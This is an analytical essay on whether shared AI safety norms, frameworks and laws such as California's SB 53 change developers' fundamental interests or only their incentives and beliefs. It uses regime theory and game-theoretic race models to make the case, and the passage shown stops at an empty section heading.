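# Do shared safety norms shape the interests of AI developers or only their beliefs?

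## What safety norms do AI developers share, and what would it mean for them to change an interest?

AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, hold one another to a loose set of expectations about safety, called safety norms. Under these norms, a responsible developer tests a new model for dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon. It publishes a policy that ties those abilities to safeguards, and it holds a model back if it cannot manage the risks. Most of these norms began as voluntary promises in 2023 and 2024, and lawmakers in California and the European Union have since written some of them into law. It is much less clear how the norms affect a company's behavior, when they affect it at all. They may change only the company's circumstances or beliefs, or they may also change what it wants.

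A developer that has finished training a model may have to choose between releasing it now and spending two more months on safety tests while a rival launches first and takes customers. OpenAI faced roughly this choice in 2026. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company reports that it held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and it concedes that its new requirements slow its releases. Nobody outside the company can tell from the delay alone why it chose to wait.

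Some invented numbers help separate the possible reasons. Suppose the two months of testing would cost the developer $100 million in lost business, a serious accident would cost it $2 billion, and the tests would prevent such an accident. If the developer puts the chance of an accident with the untested model at 2 percent, its expected loss from skipping the tests is $40 million. That is less than the cost of waiting, so it releases the model without testing.

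A norm could reverse this by changing the consequences of the release. If large customers refuse untested models, or a regulator fines companies that ship them, and this adds $80 million to the cost of skipping the tests, that cost rises to $120 million and waiting is cheaper. A material incentive is a gain or loss from outside that follows an action.

Or nothing outside changes and the developer learns something. Other companies share their test results, and it now puts the chance of an accident at 6 percent. The expected loss is again $120 million. Here the norm has worked through a belief, meaning what an actor takes to be true, including how likely harm is and what rivals will do. (If the developer came to believe that its rival would also stop to test, the $100 million would shrink instead.)

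It is also possible that the incentives and the beliefs stay exactly as they were and the developer's wants change. It comes to mind harm to strangers that would never show up in its accounts, or it simply does not want to be a company that releases untested models. Written out, the developer finishes the tests when

p × H + F + w > L

where p is the chance of an accident, H the accident's cost to the developer, F any outside penalty for skipping the tests, L the cost of waiting, and w the weight the developer gives, for its own sake, to not skipping them. Incentives move F, H and L. Beliefs move p, or the developer's estimate of the other costs. Only a change in what the developer wants moves w.

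Incentives and beliefs are harder to separate than the formula suggests. A fine has no effect if nobody at the company has heard of it, so every incentive works through some belief. The distinction depends on whether the consequences themselves changed first or only the developer's estimate of them changed.

### Two meanings of "interest"

In each of these cases one could say that the developer now has an interest in finishing the tests, but "interest" can mean two things. A fundamental interest is what an actor wants for its own sake, whether an outcome or a way of behaving. A derived interest is what the actor wants to do, given its fundamental interests, its beliefs and the incentives it faces. The developer that fears a fine and the developer that has revised its accident estimate both acquire a new derived interest, but if profit was their only fundamental interest before, it still is.

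*Integrating theories of international regimes* (Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger, 2000) uses the classic example of international trade to show how new beliefs lead actors to redefine their interests. Eighteenth-century mercantilists thought the world's wealth was fixed, so one country's gain from trade had to be another's loss and governments had no reason to cooperate. Liberal economists taught that free exchange increases total wealth. Governments that accepted this came to see trade as something from which both sides could gain, and they changed their policies accordingly. Their interests changed if "interest" means wanting lower tariffs, but a government could have wanted only national wealth throughout. The example therefore shows that derived interests changed, but not whether fundamental interests did.

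Deciding which of a developer's interests is fundamental is partly a matter of judgement. A developer may want revenue as a means to something else, such as its founders' wish to be the ones who build the technology. Anyone who claims that a norm changed a fundamental interest therefore has to identify the developer's previous fundamental interest and show that more accurate beliefs about how to satisfy it would not explain the new behaviour equally well.

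Identity is an actor's understanding of what kind of actor it is and what that role requires. It suggests another way of reaching the decision. Hasenclever and colleagues describe an actor guided by its role as asking what kind of situation this is, who it is and what obligations it has taken on, and then which action is appropriate for it. A developer whose leaders reason like this might never compare $40 million with $100 million, so w in the formula is a rather crude way to represent how they decide.

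### Norms, regimes, habits and laws

A safety norm is a shared expectation, written or unwritten, about what a responsible AI developer ought to do. Norms usually come in groups, which political scientists call regimes. The usual definition comes from *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner, 1982), which describes a regime as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures on which actors' expectations converge in one area. Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and what is right. Norms are standards of behaviour expressed as rights and obligations, and rules are specific instructions. Procedures are the prevailing practices for making collective choices.

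Krasner was writing about states, but the idea can also apply to companies. Hasenclever and colleagues point to insurance, banking and shipping, where large firms cooperate across borders under their own rules. For AI, one principle is that a capable enough model could help someone cause a catastrophe and that tests can reveal this before release. The matching norm is that a developer ought to run the tests and act on them. A rule would be the exact test result at which one company's policy requires stronger security. Procedures fit least well, since developers make few decisions together and each approves its own models.

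Krasner treats new rules or procedures as changes within a regime, and new norms or principles as a change of the regime itself. A regime weakens when practice drifts away from it. Spying under diplomatic cover and bugging embassies weakened the long-standing regime that protects foreign envoys, but Krasner takes the secrecy of these practices as a sign that they did not directly challenge its norms. The seizure of American diplomats with the Iranian government's approval did challenge them. By the same reasoning, a developer that adjusts a threshold changes a rule, while one that openly argues for releasing models regardless of test results challenges the norm.

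A norm also differs from a regularity, which is just something many actors happen to do. In the Korean War, both sides observed restraints such as not bombing each other's sanctuaries. Krasner, following the political scientist Robert Jervis, does not count this as a regime, because the restraints rested on short-term calculation and behaviour changed when interests and power did. Similarly, every AI developer presumably checks before a launch that its model produces readable text, because customers would leave otherwise. If customers stopped caring, a company could drop the checks and nobody would feel owed an explanation. But those who hold a norm of testing for dangerous abilities think a developer that skips the tests owes an explanation.

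Krasner holds that whatever the members of a regime maximise must include some sense of general obligation. Read strictly, that would make it true by definition that norms shape what actors want. His main example is less demanding. A state that accepts reciprocity gives up a short-term gain because it expects others to return the favour later, and a far-sighted egoist would do the same. It seems safer to define a norm by the shared expectation alone and to leave open why any particular developer meets it.

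A law differs from a norm in that a public authority makes and can enforce it. The two can partly overlap, and OpenAI keeps separate documents for them. In May 2026, it published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). Its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires.

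### How the shared norms arose

In July 2023 leading American AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and trust. That October OpenAI (2023) described its progress on them and announced that it was developing a framework for the most serious risks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had introduced the idea of such a policy earlier that year, and Anthropic had published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September. In December OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which it presented as one more way of meeting the July commitments. In it, OpenAI credited other organisations for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies and encouraged the rest of the industry to do something similar. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024.

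Anthropic had hoped that its policy would lead rivals to adopt similar ones, which it calls a "race to the top", and it counts the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks as a success (Anthropic, 2026). The order of events fits this account but does not show that the rivals would have written nothing otherwise, since the White House commitments also encouraged such frameworks and OpenAI cited both the commitments and Anthropic's policy.

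Also in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish a framework. Four more joined later. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects every public version of these frameworks. Seven of the twelve developers that have published one first did so between 3 and 17 February 2025, around the time of the next summit, in Paris. According to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), an industry alliance organised Chinese firms to sign an AI safety commitment of their own.

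Legislators then built on the companies' frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. The California State Assembly's analysis describes the bill as relying on transparency and as much narrower than SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and noted that it preserves flexibility in how developers implement their safety measures. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must also maintain a framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. These laws add penalties to the norm, but SB 53 still leaves each developer to define most of its own thresholds, so developers' expectations of one another still affect what a framework contains.

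### What a safety framework commits a developer to

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer promises that, if a model proves to have certain abilities, it will put specified safeguards in place before going further. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds. A model reaches "High" capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before deploying it. If a model could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, it reaches "Critical" capability, and the safeguards must be in place while OpenAI is still developing it.

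In August 2026, OpenAI had to consider whether a model had reached the second threshold. For cyberattacks, Critical means that a model can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or attack well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Astra, then unreleased, did well enough in early tests that the company could not rule this out. OpenAI paused any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It had not classified the model as Critical, but acted because it was uncertain. Anthropic describes the same problem with biology, where its models pass most of the quick tests and the slower studies remain ambiguous. When a developer makes a conditional promise, someone has to decide whether the condition holds, and both what they believe and what they want can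 affect that decision.

The number of developers with a framework has not changed since December 2025, when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Zhu also counted twelve in September 2026. Eight of the twenty companies that signed at Seoul or joined later are not among the twelve. Six of the eight had published no framework by late 2025, according to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They include Mistral AI and the Chinese companies Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework dealt with AI that runs on its devices.

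The twelve do not all promise the same things. METR compared them as they stood in December 2025:

| Element | Frameworks that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Some form of accountability | 12 |
| Protection of the model's weights against theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |

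More developers have thus written down an expectation that they protect a model than an expectation that they stop. The wording is also often loose. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found commitments so vague that it is hard to predict what a company will decide or to establish afterwards whether it kept its word. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that five leading companies produced fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but finds that these have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds or independent audits. Krasner's definition of a regime requires expectations to converge, and by that standard the regime among AI developers is thin. A rival can expect a leading developer to run some tests and publish some policy, but cannot be at all sure that the developer will hold back a particular model.

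### Whose interest?

So far this section has treated the developer as one person with wants and beliefs, but its parts may relate differently to the same norm. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. In the choice about the two months of testing, a researcher may want the tests because she fears what the model could do, a product manager because no launch gets approved without them, and the chief executive because a large customer has asked for them. The formal policy has no interests of its own. Leaders wrote it and can rewrite it, but while it is in force it changes what everyone else at the company can get done. Anthropic intended its own policy to work this way, as an "internal forcing function"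 that would make safeguards a requirement for launch across a growing organisation.

A company's interest can therefore change even if nobody in it changes what they want. People with different priorities may join or leave, or a new procedure may give one group a veto. So leaders' motives, staff motives and formal policy need separate attention wherever they could differ.

The terms used here come from political scientists who asked, in the 1980s and 1990s, why governments follow shared rules when no higher authority enforces them. Rationalism takes an actor's fundamental interests as given and explains its behaviour by incentives and information. Weak cognitivism holds that shared knowledge, especially beliefs about cause and effect, changes how actors see their interests. Strong cognitivism holds that norms and social roles help form actors' identities and fundamental interests. Hasenclever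 and colleagues argue that rationalism can incorporate weak cognitivism as an earlier step in the same causal chain, but not strong cognitivism, because it starts from a different idea of what an actor is.

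## How can a norm change what it pays a developer to do?

A rationalist would explain the developer's choice about the two months of testing by what it stands to lose from an accident, from penalties for skipping the tests and from waiting. The explanation would hold constant w, the weight the developer gives to testing for its own sake. In *Regimes as Links Between States*, Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger (1997) say the reason for this is largely methodological. If researchers could explain any change in behaviour by saying that the actor's wants had changed, their explanations would be empty. Rationalists therefore assume that preferences are stable, and in the strictest versions that all actors share the same ones. Differences in behaviour must then come from differences in circumstances.

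The most important circumstance for an AI developer is probably what its rival does. In the earlier example, waiting put the developer at a disadvantage mainly because another company would launch first. Each developer's best choice therefore depends on the other's, and game theory is the usual tool for analyzing such choices.

### Two developers, two games

Suppose developers A and B have each finished a model, and each must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to test it fully. If both test, they share the market and accidents are unlikely, so each gets a payoff of 3. If only one tests, the other launches first and takes its customers, so the one that tested gets 0 and the other gets 4. If both skip full testing, they share the market but run a higher risk of an accident, so each gets 1. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

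| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A skips** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B tests, A earns 4 by skipping and 3 by testing. If B skips, A earns 1 by skipping and 0 by testing. Skipping is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both skip and earn 1 when they could have earned 3 by both testing. Trust does not help, because A would skip even if it were certain that B would test.

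Now suppose large customers avoid an untested model whenever they can buy a tested one. If only one developer skips testing, it earns 2 instead of 4. If both skip, customers have no tested model to buy, and the payoff stays at 1.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A skips** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is an assurance game. A prefers to test if B tests (3 against 2) and to skip if B skips (1 against 0). The outcomes where both test and where both skip are stable. With these numbers, A tests if it thinks the chance that B will test is above one half.

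With the payoffs in the first table, a government could also fine each developer 2 for skipping testing. Skipping would then earn 2 against a rival that tests and −1 against one that skips. Testing would be the better choice in both cases, so A would not need to trust B. The customers and the fine change what A does, but A's goal is still profit.

Which game real developers are in depends partly on how dangerous the technology is. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies whose profits rise with their own technology and fall with their rival's. Pushing the most advanced technology further also risks an event that permanently ends both companies' profits. A company deciding whether to go a little further weighs the percentage gain in its future profits against the chance of losing them all in the meantime. It continues whatever its rival does when the risk is low, but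 when the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival also stops.

Their later model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), lets the companies slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at its own pace. At low risk, racing is the only stable pattern of this kind. At intermediate risk, both racing and mutual restraint are stable, and at high risk racing no longer is. Fudenberg and Koh get restraint even though they assume the companies care only about their own profits. They note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the companies also counted losses to society.

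People often argue that if "we" don't build the technology, "they" will, which treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, disputes this and invites readers to enter their own probability of catastrophe. That probability seems the right quantity to argue about, since its value can determine whether the same profit-seeking companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or a different game.

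### What a norm adds

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, monitoring alone doesn't change whether a developer tests, because each developer scores higher by skipping even when everyone can see it. Monitoring starts to matter when the developers will meet again. Suppose A and B release new models regularly, and each tests its models until it sees the other skip, then never tests again. By skipping, A gains one point now (4 instead of 3) and loses two in every later round (1 instead of 3). A keeps testing if it values each round more than a third as much as the round before.

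If B needs three rounds to notice that A has stopped testing, A collects the extra point three times before it loses anything. In that case, A keeps testing only if it values each round at more than about 69 percent of the one before. Companies must be more patient to cooperate when detection is slower.

Hasenclever and colleagues describe how regimes make cheating less attractive. Monitoring shortens the time during which a cheat can exploit others. Shared rules also link separate dealings, so a breach in one can hurt an actor in another. Monitoring is the weak point for AI developers, because companies use models internally before releasing them and outsiders may not see what those models can do. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a longer delay before capabilities become visible makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

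In the assurance game, A would like to test and mainly needs to know that B will too. Even here, faster monitoring has a drawback. In *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is irreversible, each company would like to stop only after confirming that the other has. Faster detection reduces the downside of waiting for that confirmation. At intermediate levels of trust, this can eliminate the outcome in which both stop early, until detection becomes fast enough to restore it. If each company thinks it too likely that the other will never stop, every equilibrium of the model ends in disaster.

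Monitoring is also of little use if nobody agrees on what counts as a breach. A might test for two months and B for two weeks, and both could truthfully say they had tested. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that unclear agreements may not clearly separate compliance from breach, so companies have nothing definite to respond to. A norm helps when it defines a breach in advance, for example by naming the tests and the result at which a release must stop. Many of the published frameworks are too vague to do this.

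Someone must then respond to the breach, which is harder than it looks in the tables. According to Hasenclever and colleagues, retaliation requires that members identify the offender, that the punishment hit only the offender, and that somebody be willing to bear the burden of punishing. If A skips its tests and B retaliates by skipping its own, B endangers the public and puts pressure on every other developer. Refusing to share research with A, or reporting it to a regulator, would be better targeted.

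### Why keep a rule on the day it becomes inconvenient?

The political scientist Robert Keohane gave the best-known rationalist answer in *After Hegemony* (1984), and Hasenclever and colleagues examine it closely. In his account, states are egoists that maintain a regime as long as it is useful to them. Because regimes are hard to build, states may still obey a rule that no longer suits them. If they let the regime collapse, they might have to negotiate another from scratch or end up with none, so even a mediocre regime can be worth keeping. Keohane calls this sunk costs, though the argument depends on how hard the regime would be to replace.

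Hasenclever and colleagues think this undermines the rest of Keohane's theory. The theory holds that states need regimes because cooperation is hard to arrange, but building a regime also takes cooperation that is hard to arrange. If states can manage that without a regime, it is unclear why they need one.

The argument also requires members to believe that a violation would cause the whole regime to collapse. They could in principle agree to abandon all cooperation after any breach, a threat that would be self-enforcing, but governments treat breaches by friends and enemies differently. Hasenclever and colleagues add that there was still no strong evidence of high renegotiation costs.

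The sunk-cost argument looks even weaker for AI developers. Each company writes its own safety framework, and if it drops a promise, its rivals' frameworks remain in force. Testing teams would take time to rebuild, and so would confidence that rivals will hold back, though developers may never have had much of that confidence.

Keohane's other reason is reputation. A regime sets standards for judging an actor's conduct, and an actor that breaks its word becomes a less attractive partner in future deals. Hasenclever and colleagues object that a good reputation should matter most where partners cannot observe each other, while regimes are supposed to make conduct visible. If a breach would be seen and probably punished, compliance shows only that the actor wants to avoid punishment, not how it would behave unobserved. They also cite work by the political scientist Jonathan Mercer that found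 very little support for the idea that policymakers weigh other states' reputations. Governments seem to look mostly at the interests and capacities relevant to the issue.

Hasenclever and colleagues conclude from these objections that rationalism predicts less stable cooperation than states achieve. That may be a fair criticism for long-lived agreements between governments. It applies less to AI, where the norms are only a few years old and the regime is thin, so there is not yet much cooperation beyond what rationalism predicts.

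The objection to reputation is also weaker for companies. Customers and job applicants can see that a developer delayed a launch, but they can hardly see how carefully it tested. A developer that keeps an expensive promise reveals something about itself when the penalty for breaking it is small, but it would reveal less if breaking the promise brought a large, certain fine.

### The first models of AI developers

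Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then all at OpenAI, gave an early account of AI safety as a problem of this type. Write p for the chance that the other developer will develop responsibly. Let a be the payoff when both do so, b the payoff from doing so alone, c the payoff from being the only one that does not, and d the payoff when neither does. A developer cooperates when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

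No value of p satisfies this condition with the prisoner's dilemma numbers, but any p above one half does with the assurance numbers. Askell and colleagues use the formula's five terms to derive five factors that favour cooperation.

| Factor | Change in the formula | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | p rises | A developer gets evidence that its rival really tests |
| Shared upside | a rises | Customers pay more for safe models |
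| Low exposure | b rises | A cautious developer loses fewer customers by waiting |
| Low advantage | c falls | A regulator fines a developer that skips alone |
| Shared downside | d falls | Courts hold both developers liable if both skip |

The factors interact. If a fine lowers c, the rival is more likely to cooperate too, which raises p.

Markets, liability law and regulation already supply some of these incentives in most industries. Askell and colleagues expected all three to be weaker for AI. Neither customers nor regulators can easily judge how safe a complex model is, and much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product. A company also cannot lose more than it owns, which caps the accident cost H however large the damage to everyone else.

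Speed is valuable if the first company to market keeps its lead. Askell and colleagues grant that latecomers often do better in other industries, and they present their analysis as a pessimistic case. They doubt that companies care only about profit, but they assume it because other motives would mostly favour caution. They also warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can make them behave that way.

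*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models several companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety, rather than choosing whether to test or skip testing. Speed raises a company's chance of being first, while safety lowers the risk of a catastrophe but delays the company's AGI. Being first is worth a great deal, and a catastrophe harms every company no matter which one caused it.

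In this model, adding companies makes the race more dangerous, even if the industry's total resources stay the same. Each company shifts a larger share of its budget to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does. Beyond a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though AGI's arrival has a negative expected value for them.

This could happen in a hypothetical race between five companies for a prize worth 100. Each company would lose 100 in a catastrophe, and the chance of a catastrophe is 25 percent when all five race. If there is no catastrophe, each company has a one in five chance of winning, so its expected gain is 0.75 × 0.2 × 100, or 15. Its expected loss is 25, so on average it is 10 worse off than if nobody built AGI.

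If it withdraws, however, the other four keep racing and the chance of catastrophe falls only to, say, 23 percent. It then has an expected loss of 23 and no chance at the prize. Racing is the less bad option for each company, though all five would prefer that no one raced. A company can therefore race even though its own leaders understand the risk, care about it, and consider racing a bad bet.

In this model, a credible promise by one company can slow the others. Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita explain to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where both work, that companies sacrifice safety to keep pace with their rivals. If one company convincingly commits to spend more on safety and move more cautiously, the others have less pressure to keep up, and all of them can end up better off. (In the two-by-two prisoner's dilemma, B would skip no matter what A promised. Here B chooses how much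 to spend on speed, and does better by spending less when its rival is slower.) A safety framework could serve as such a commitment, but rivals have no reason to believe it unless breaking or rewriting it would hurt the company.

The same logic explains why a company might ask for regulation out of self-interest. Rules that bind everyone relieve each company of the pressure to cut safety for speed, so the several AI leaders who have called for rules need not have acted from public spirit. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who suggest a less flattering profit motive, which is that regulation could protect established companies from competition. A call for regulation is therefore poor evidence about what a developer wants.

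Only some interventions help in the model. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are fewer companies than the critical number, it can also make the outcome safer, because companies spend part of the extra resources on safety. Above that number, extra resources increase risk. A public project that puts safety first can make private companies more cautious.

### When the norm becomes law

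California's SB 53 changes some of these payoffs directly. According to AGORA's database copy of the act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the heaviest duties fall on developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and release summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments with each new model. The act defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

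The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident puts people in imminent danger. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks or its compliance with its framework, and it may not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers.

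The act provides both monitoring and a standard for recognising a breach. The monitoring helps the state more than it helps rivals, because the summaries about internal models are confidential. The standard is the developer's own framework, so a developer that breaks its published policy now also breaks the law. This gives developers a reason to promise less. Breaking a precise promise may lead to a fine, but a developer can withdraw the promise first if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Vague promises are also safer for the developer because they are hard to break. OpenAI and Anthropic also keep separate documents for legal compliance, so the law may not cover some of their voluntary promises.

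The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only California's Attorney General can sue for it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill originally set the maximum at $10 million. The vetoed SB 1047 would have allowed much larger penalties, which Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* gives as up to 10 percent of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones.

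SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million equals about 17 hours of revenue for the smallest developer under the law's full duties, whose annual revenue is just above $500 million. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, it equals 26 minutes. In the earlier example, skipping the tests had an expected cost of $40 million and waiting cost $100 million. Adding one maximum fine raises the cost of skipping to $41 million, so the developer still skips. Under SB 1047, a first violation involving a model that took $1 billion of computing power to train could have cost $100 million, enough to reverse the decision if the fine was certain.

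*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, with companies designing their own safeguards and public bodies checking their claims. Deterrence was not the law's main purpose. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also defends mandatory transparency as the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. California has since adopted one law that creates a framework for independent audits of AI systems and another that sets up a state registry of auditors with standards for their independence, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

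New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish a framework and report safety incidents. It takes effect in January 2027 and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois followed in mid-2026. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes enforcement in the three states as nearly identical, but only Illinois's frontier law requires large developers to undergo independent audits. OpenAI has endorsed the shared approach as the basis for a national standard.

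The state laws may not last. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of the most advanced AI, and KPMG (2026) warns that federal policy may lead to challenges to some state laws or override them. A developer that expects the laws to be struck down or overridden will give the fines even less weight.

The largest fines are in the European Union, where breaches of the AI Act can now bring fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. One way for developers to show compliance with the Act is to sign the voluntary Code of Practice. Those that sign agree to assess and reduce the most serious risks from their models, report on each model to the EU's AI Office and notify it of serious incidents.

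For the developer with $20 billion in revenue, that is $600 million. In the testing example, even a one-in-five chance of the full fine would add $120 million to the expected cost of skipping the tests, making it cheaper to wait. A fine this large could plausibly change a launch decision for a company that cares only about profit, but penalties can also weaken moral motives for keeping a norm.

### Lawsuits, customers, investors and recruits

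Breaking a published safety promise can also cost a developer money under older laws, because American consumer-protection law forbids companies to deceive their customers and a broken promise may count as deception. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026) reports that a large social media company settled with 47 states and other US jurisdictions for up to $17.1 billion in August 2026, after litigation over products that allegedly hooked young users. That is 17,100 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. The case was about harm to children rather than a broken safety framework, so it shows how much states can recover from a technology company but not how likely they are to win a case over a skipped safety test.

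Customers may pay more for a model they consider safe, investors may avoid a company that faces large lawsuits, and researchers may prefer an employer that keeps its word. Each of these would make following the norm more profitable. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that developers who delay a release for more testing risk losing market share to less cautious competitors.

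Recruitment raises a further difficulty for a purely rationalist account. Suppose a developer follows a safety norm only because talented researchers would otherwise leave. The company's fundamental interest is still profit, but the incentive exists because the researchers care about safety for its own sake. Customers who avoid a careless company on principle create the same kind of incentive. A developer's material incentives can therefore depend on how a norm has changed what other people want, and rationalism has to take those wants as given.

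The laws set maximum fines, but the size of a fine doesn't show how much it changes behaviour. The effects of a developer's safety record on its sales, funding and hiring seem to be largely unmeasured. For voluntary safety measures in general, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds only limited evidence of long-term effectiveness. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) quantifies the incentive to race, separating the effects of companies' impatience, the risk they impose on others and their competition for position. Its estimates come from a model calibrated to a period of rapid AI progress, so they describe how strong the incentives would be under the model's assumptions, not how strongly any developer has responded to them.

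## How can shared knowledge change what developers believe is in their interest?

The developer skipped its two months of tests because it put the chance of an accident at 2 percent. If its estimate had been above 5 percent, it would have waited even without fines or worried customers. Rationalists take such an estimate as their starting point and work out what follows from it. According to *Knowledge-based theories* (Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger, 2009), cognitivists object that taking interests as given ignores a large source of variation in behaviour. Two developers with the same costs and the same rival could make opposite decisions because one thinks an accident is more likely.

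Weak cognitivists try to explain how decision-makers come to believe that a policy serves their interests. Hasenclever and colleagues describe them as arguing that rationalists underrate how uncertain decision-makers are and how much they can learn. Uncertain leaders look for reliable knowledge about causes and effects, which gives influence to the people who can supply it. If the leaders accept what they hear, they may conclude that a different policy serves their interests, even if their ultimate goals haven't changed.

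### From ideas to interests

The political scientists Judith Goldstein and Robert Keohane distinguish three types of idea. World views, the broadest type, concern what the world is like and what is possible in it. Religions are examples, and the belief that machines will one day outthink people may be another. Principled beliefs are about right and wrong, such as the belief that a company should not risk strangers' lives. Causal beliefs are about which actions lead to which results, such as the belief that a particular model would help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Weak cognitivism is mostly about causal beliefs. A safety norm usually contains a principled belief too, and if a developer comes to hold that belief for its own sake, strong cognitivism describes the change better.

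The trade example shows how a causal belief can change a derived interest. Suppose countries A and B care only about their own wealth, and each decides whether to open its market or protect it with tariffs. The table gives invented figures for the wealth their governments expect under three beliefs, listing A's first.

| Belief about trade | Both open | Only A opens | Both closed |
|---|---|---|---|
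| Total wealth is fixed | 5, 5 | 4, 6 | 5, 5 |
| Trade adds wealth, but a country gains from its own tariffs | 7, 7 | 4, 8 | 5, 5 |
| Trade adds wealth, and a country loses from its own tariffs | 7, 7 | 6, 6 | 5, 5 |

Governments that think wealth is fixed have nothing to negotiate about. They believe each country gets a payoff of 5 whether both markets are open or both are closed, and that a country that opens alone loses.

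Once the two governments believe that trade creates wealth, opening both markets gives each a payoff of 7. But if they also think a country gains from its own tariffs, B would rather keep its market closed while A opens, for a payoff of 8 instead of 7, and A has the same incentive. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a regime that monitors tariffs could help them both. If they instead think that tariffs hurt the country that imposes them, each opens its market whatever the other does. Hasenclever and colleagues point out that cooperation then arises without a regime. The governments' beliefs therefore determine whether they see any value in cooperation and whether they need rules to achieve it.

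AI developers could go through a similar change. Suppose two of them share a market worth 10 and think their models are harmless. Each gets 5 whether both test or neither does, so they would gain nothing by agreeing to test. Then they learn that if neither tests, there is a one in five chance of an accident that closes the market for good. Each can now expect only 4 on average if neither tests, so they have a reason to negotiate. Either might still do better by skipping the tests alone, so the new belief makes an agreement attractive but doesn't ensure that they keep it.

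Ideas can also matter later, when actors already want to cooperate but could do so in several ways. An idea that everyone recognises can then serve as a focal point, an obvious solution that each actor expects the others to choose. Hasenclever and colleagues take their example from the political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and Barry Weingast. In the mid-1980s, members of the European Community wanted freer trade with one another, partly because they were losing ground to the United States and Japan. They built on the *Cassis de Dijon* court ruling of the late 1970s, which required each country to admit goods that another member legally produced and sold. They could instead have written common standards for every product or cut back their national rules. Economic interest explains why they wanted an agreement, and the ruling helps explain why they chose this one. Garrett and Weingast expect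 such ideas to matter most when the options divide the gains fairly evenly and no party is much more powerful than the rest.

The "if-then" structure of safety frameworks may have been a focal point of this kind. Developers that had made promises to the White House needed a way to show they were keeping them, and Anthropic's policy provided a ready-made format. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may also have learned something about the risks from the policy. But a developer could copy the format because it was available and respectable, without changing its estimate of any risk.

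### Experts and the demand for them

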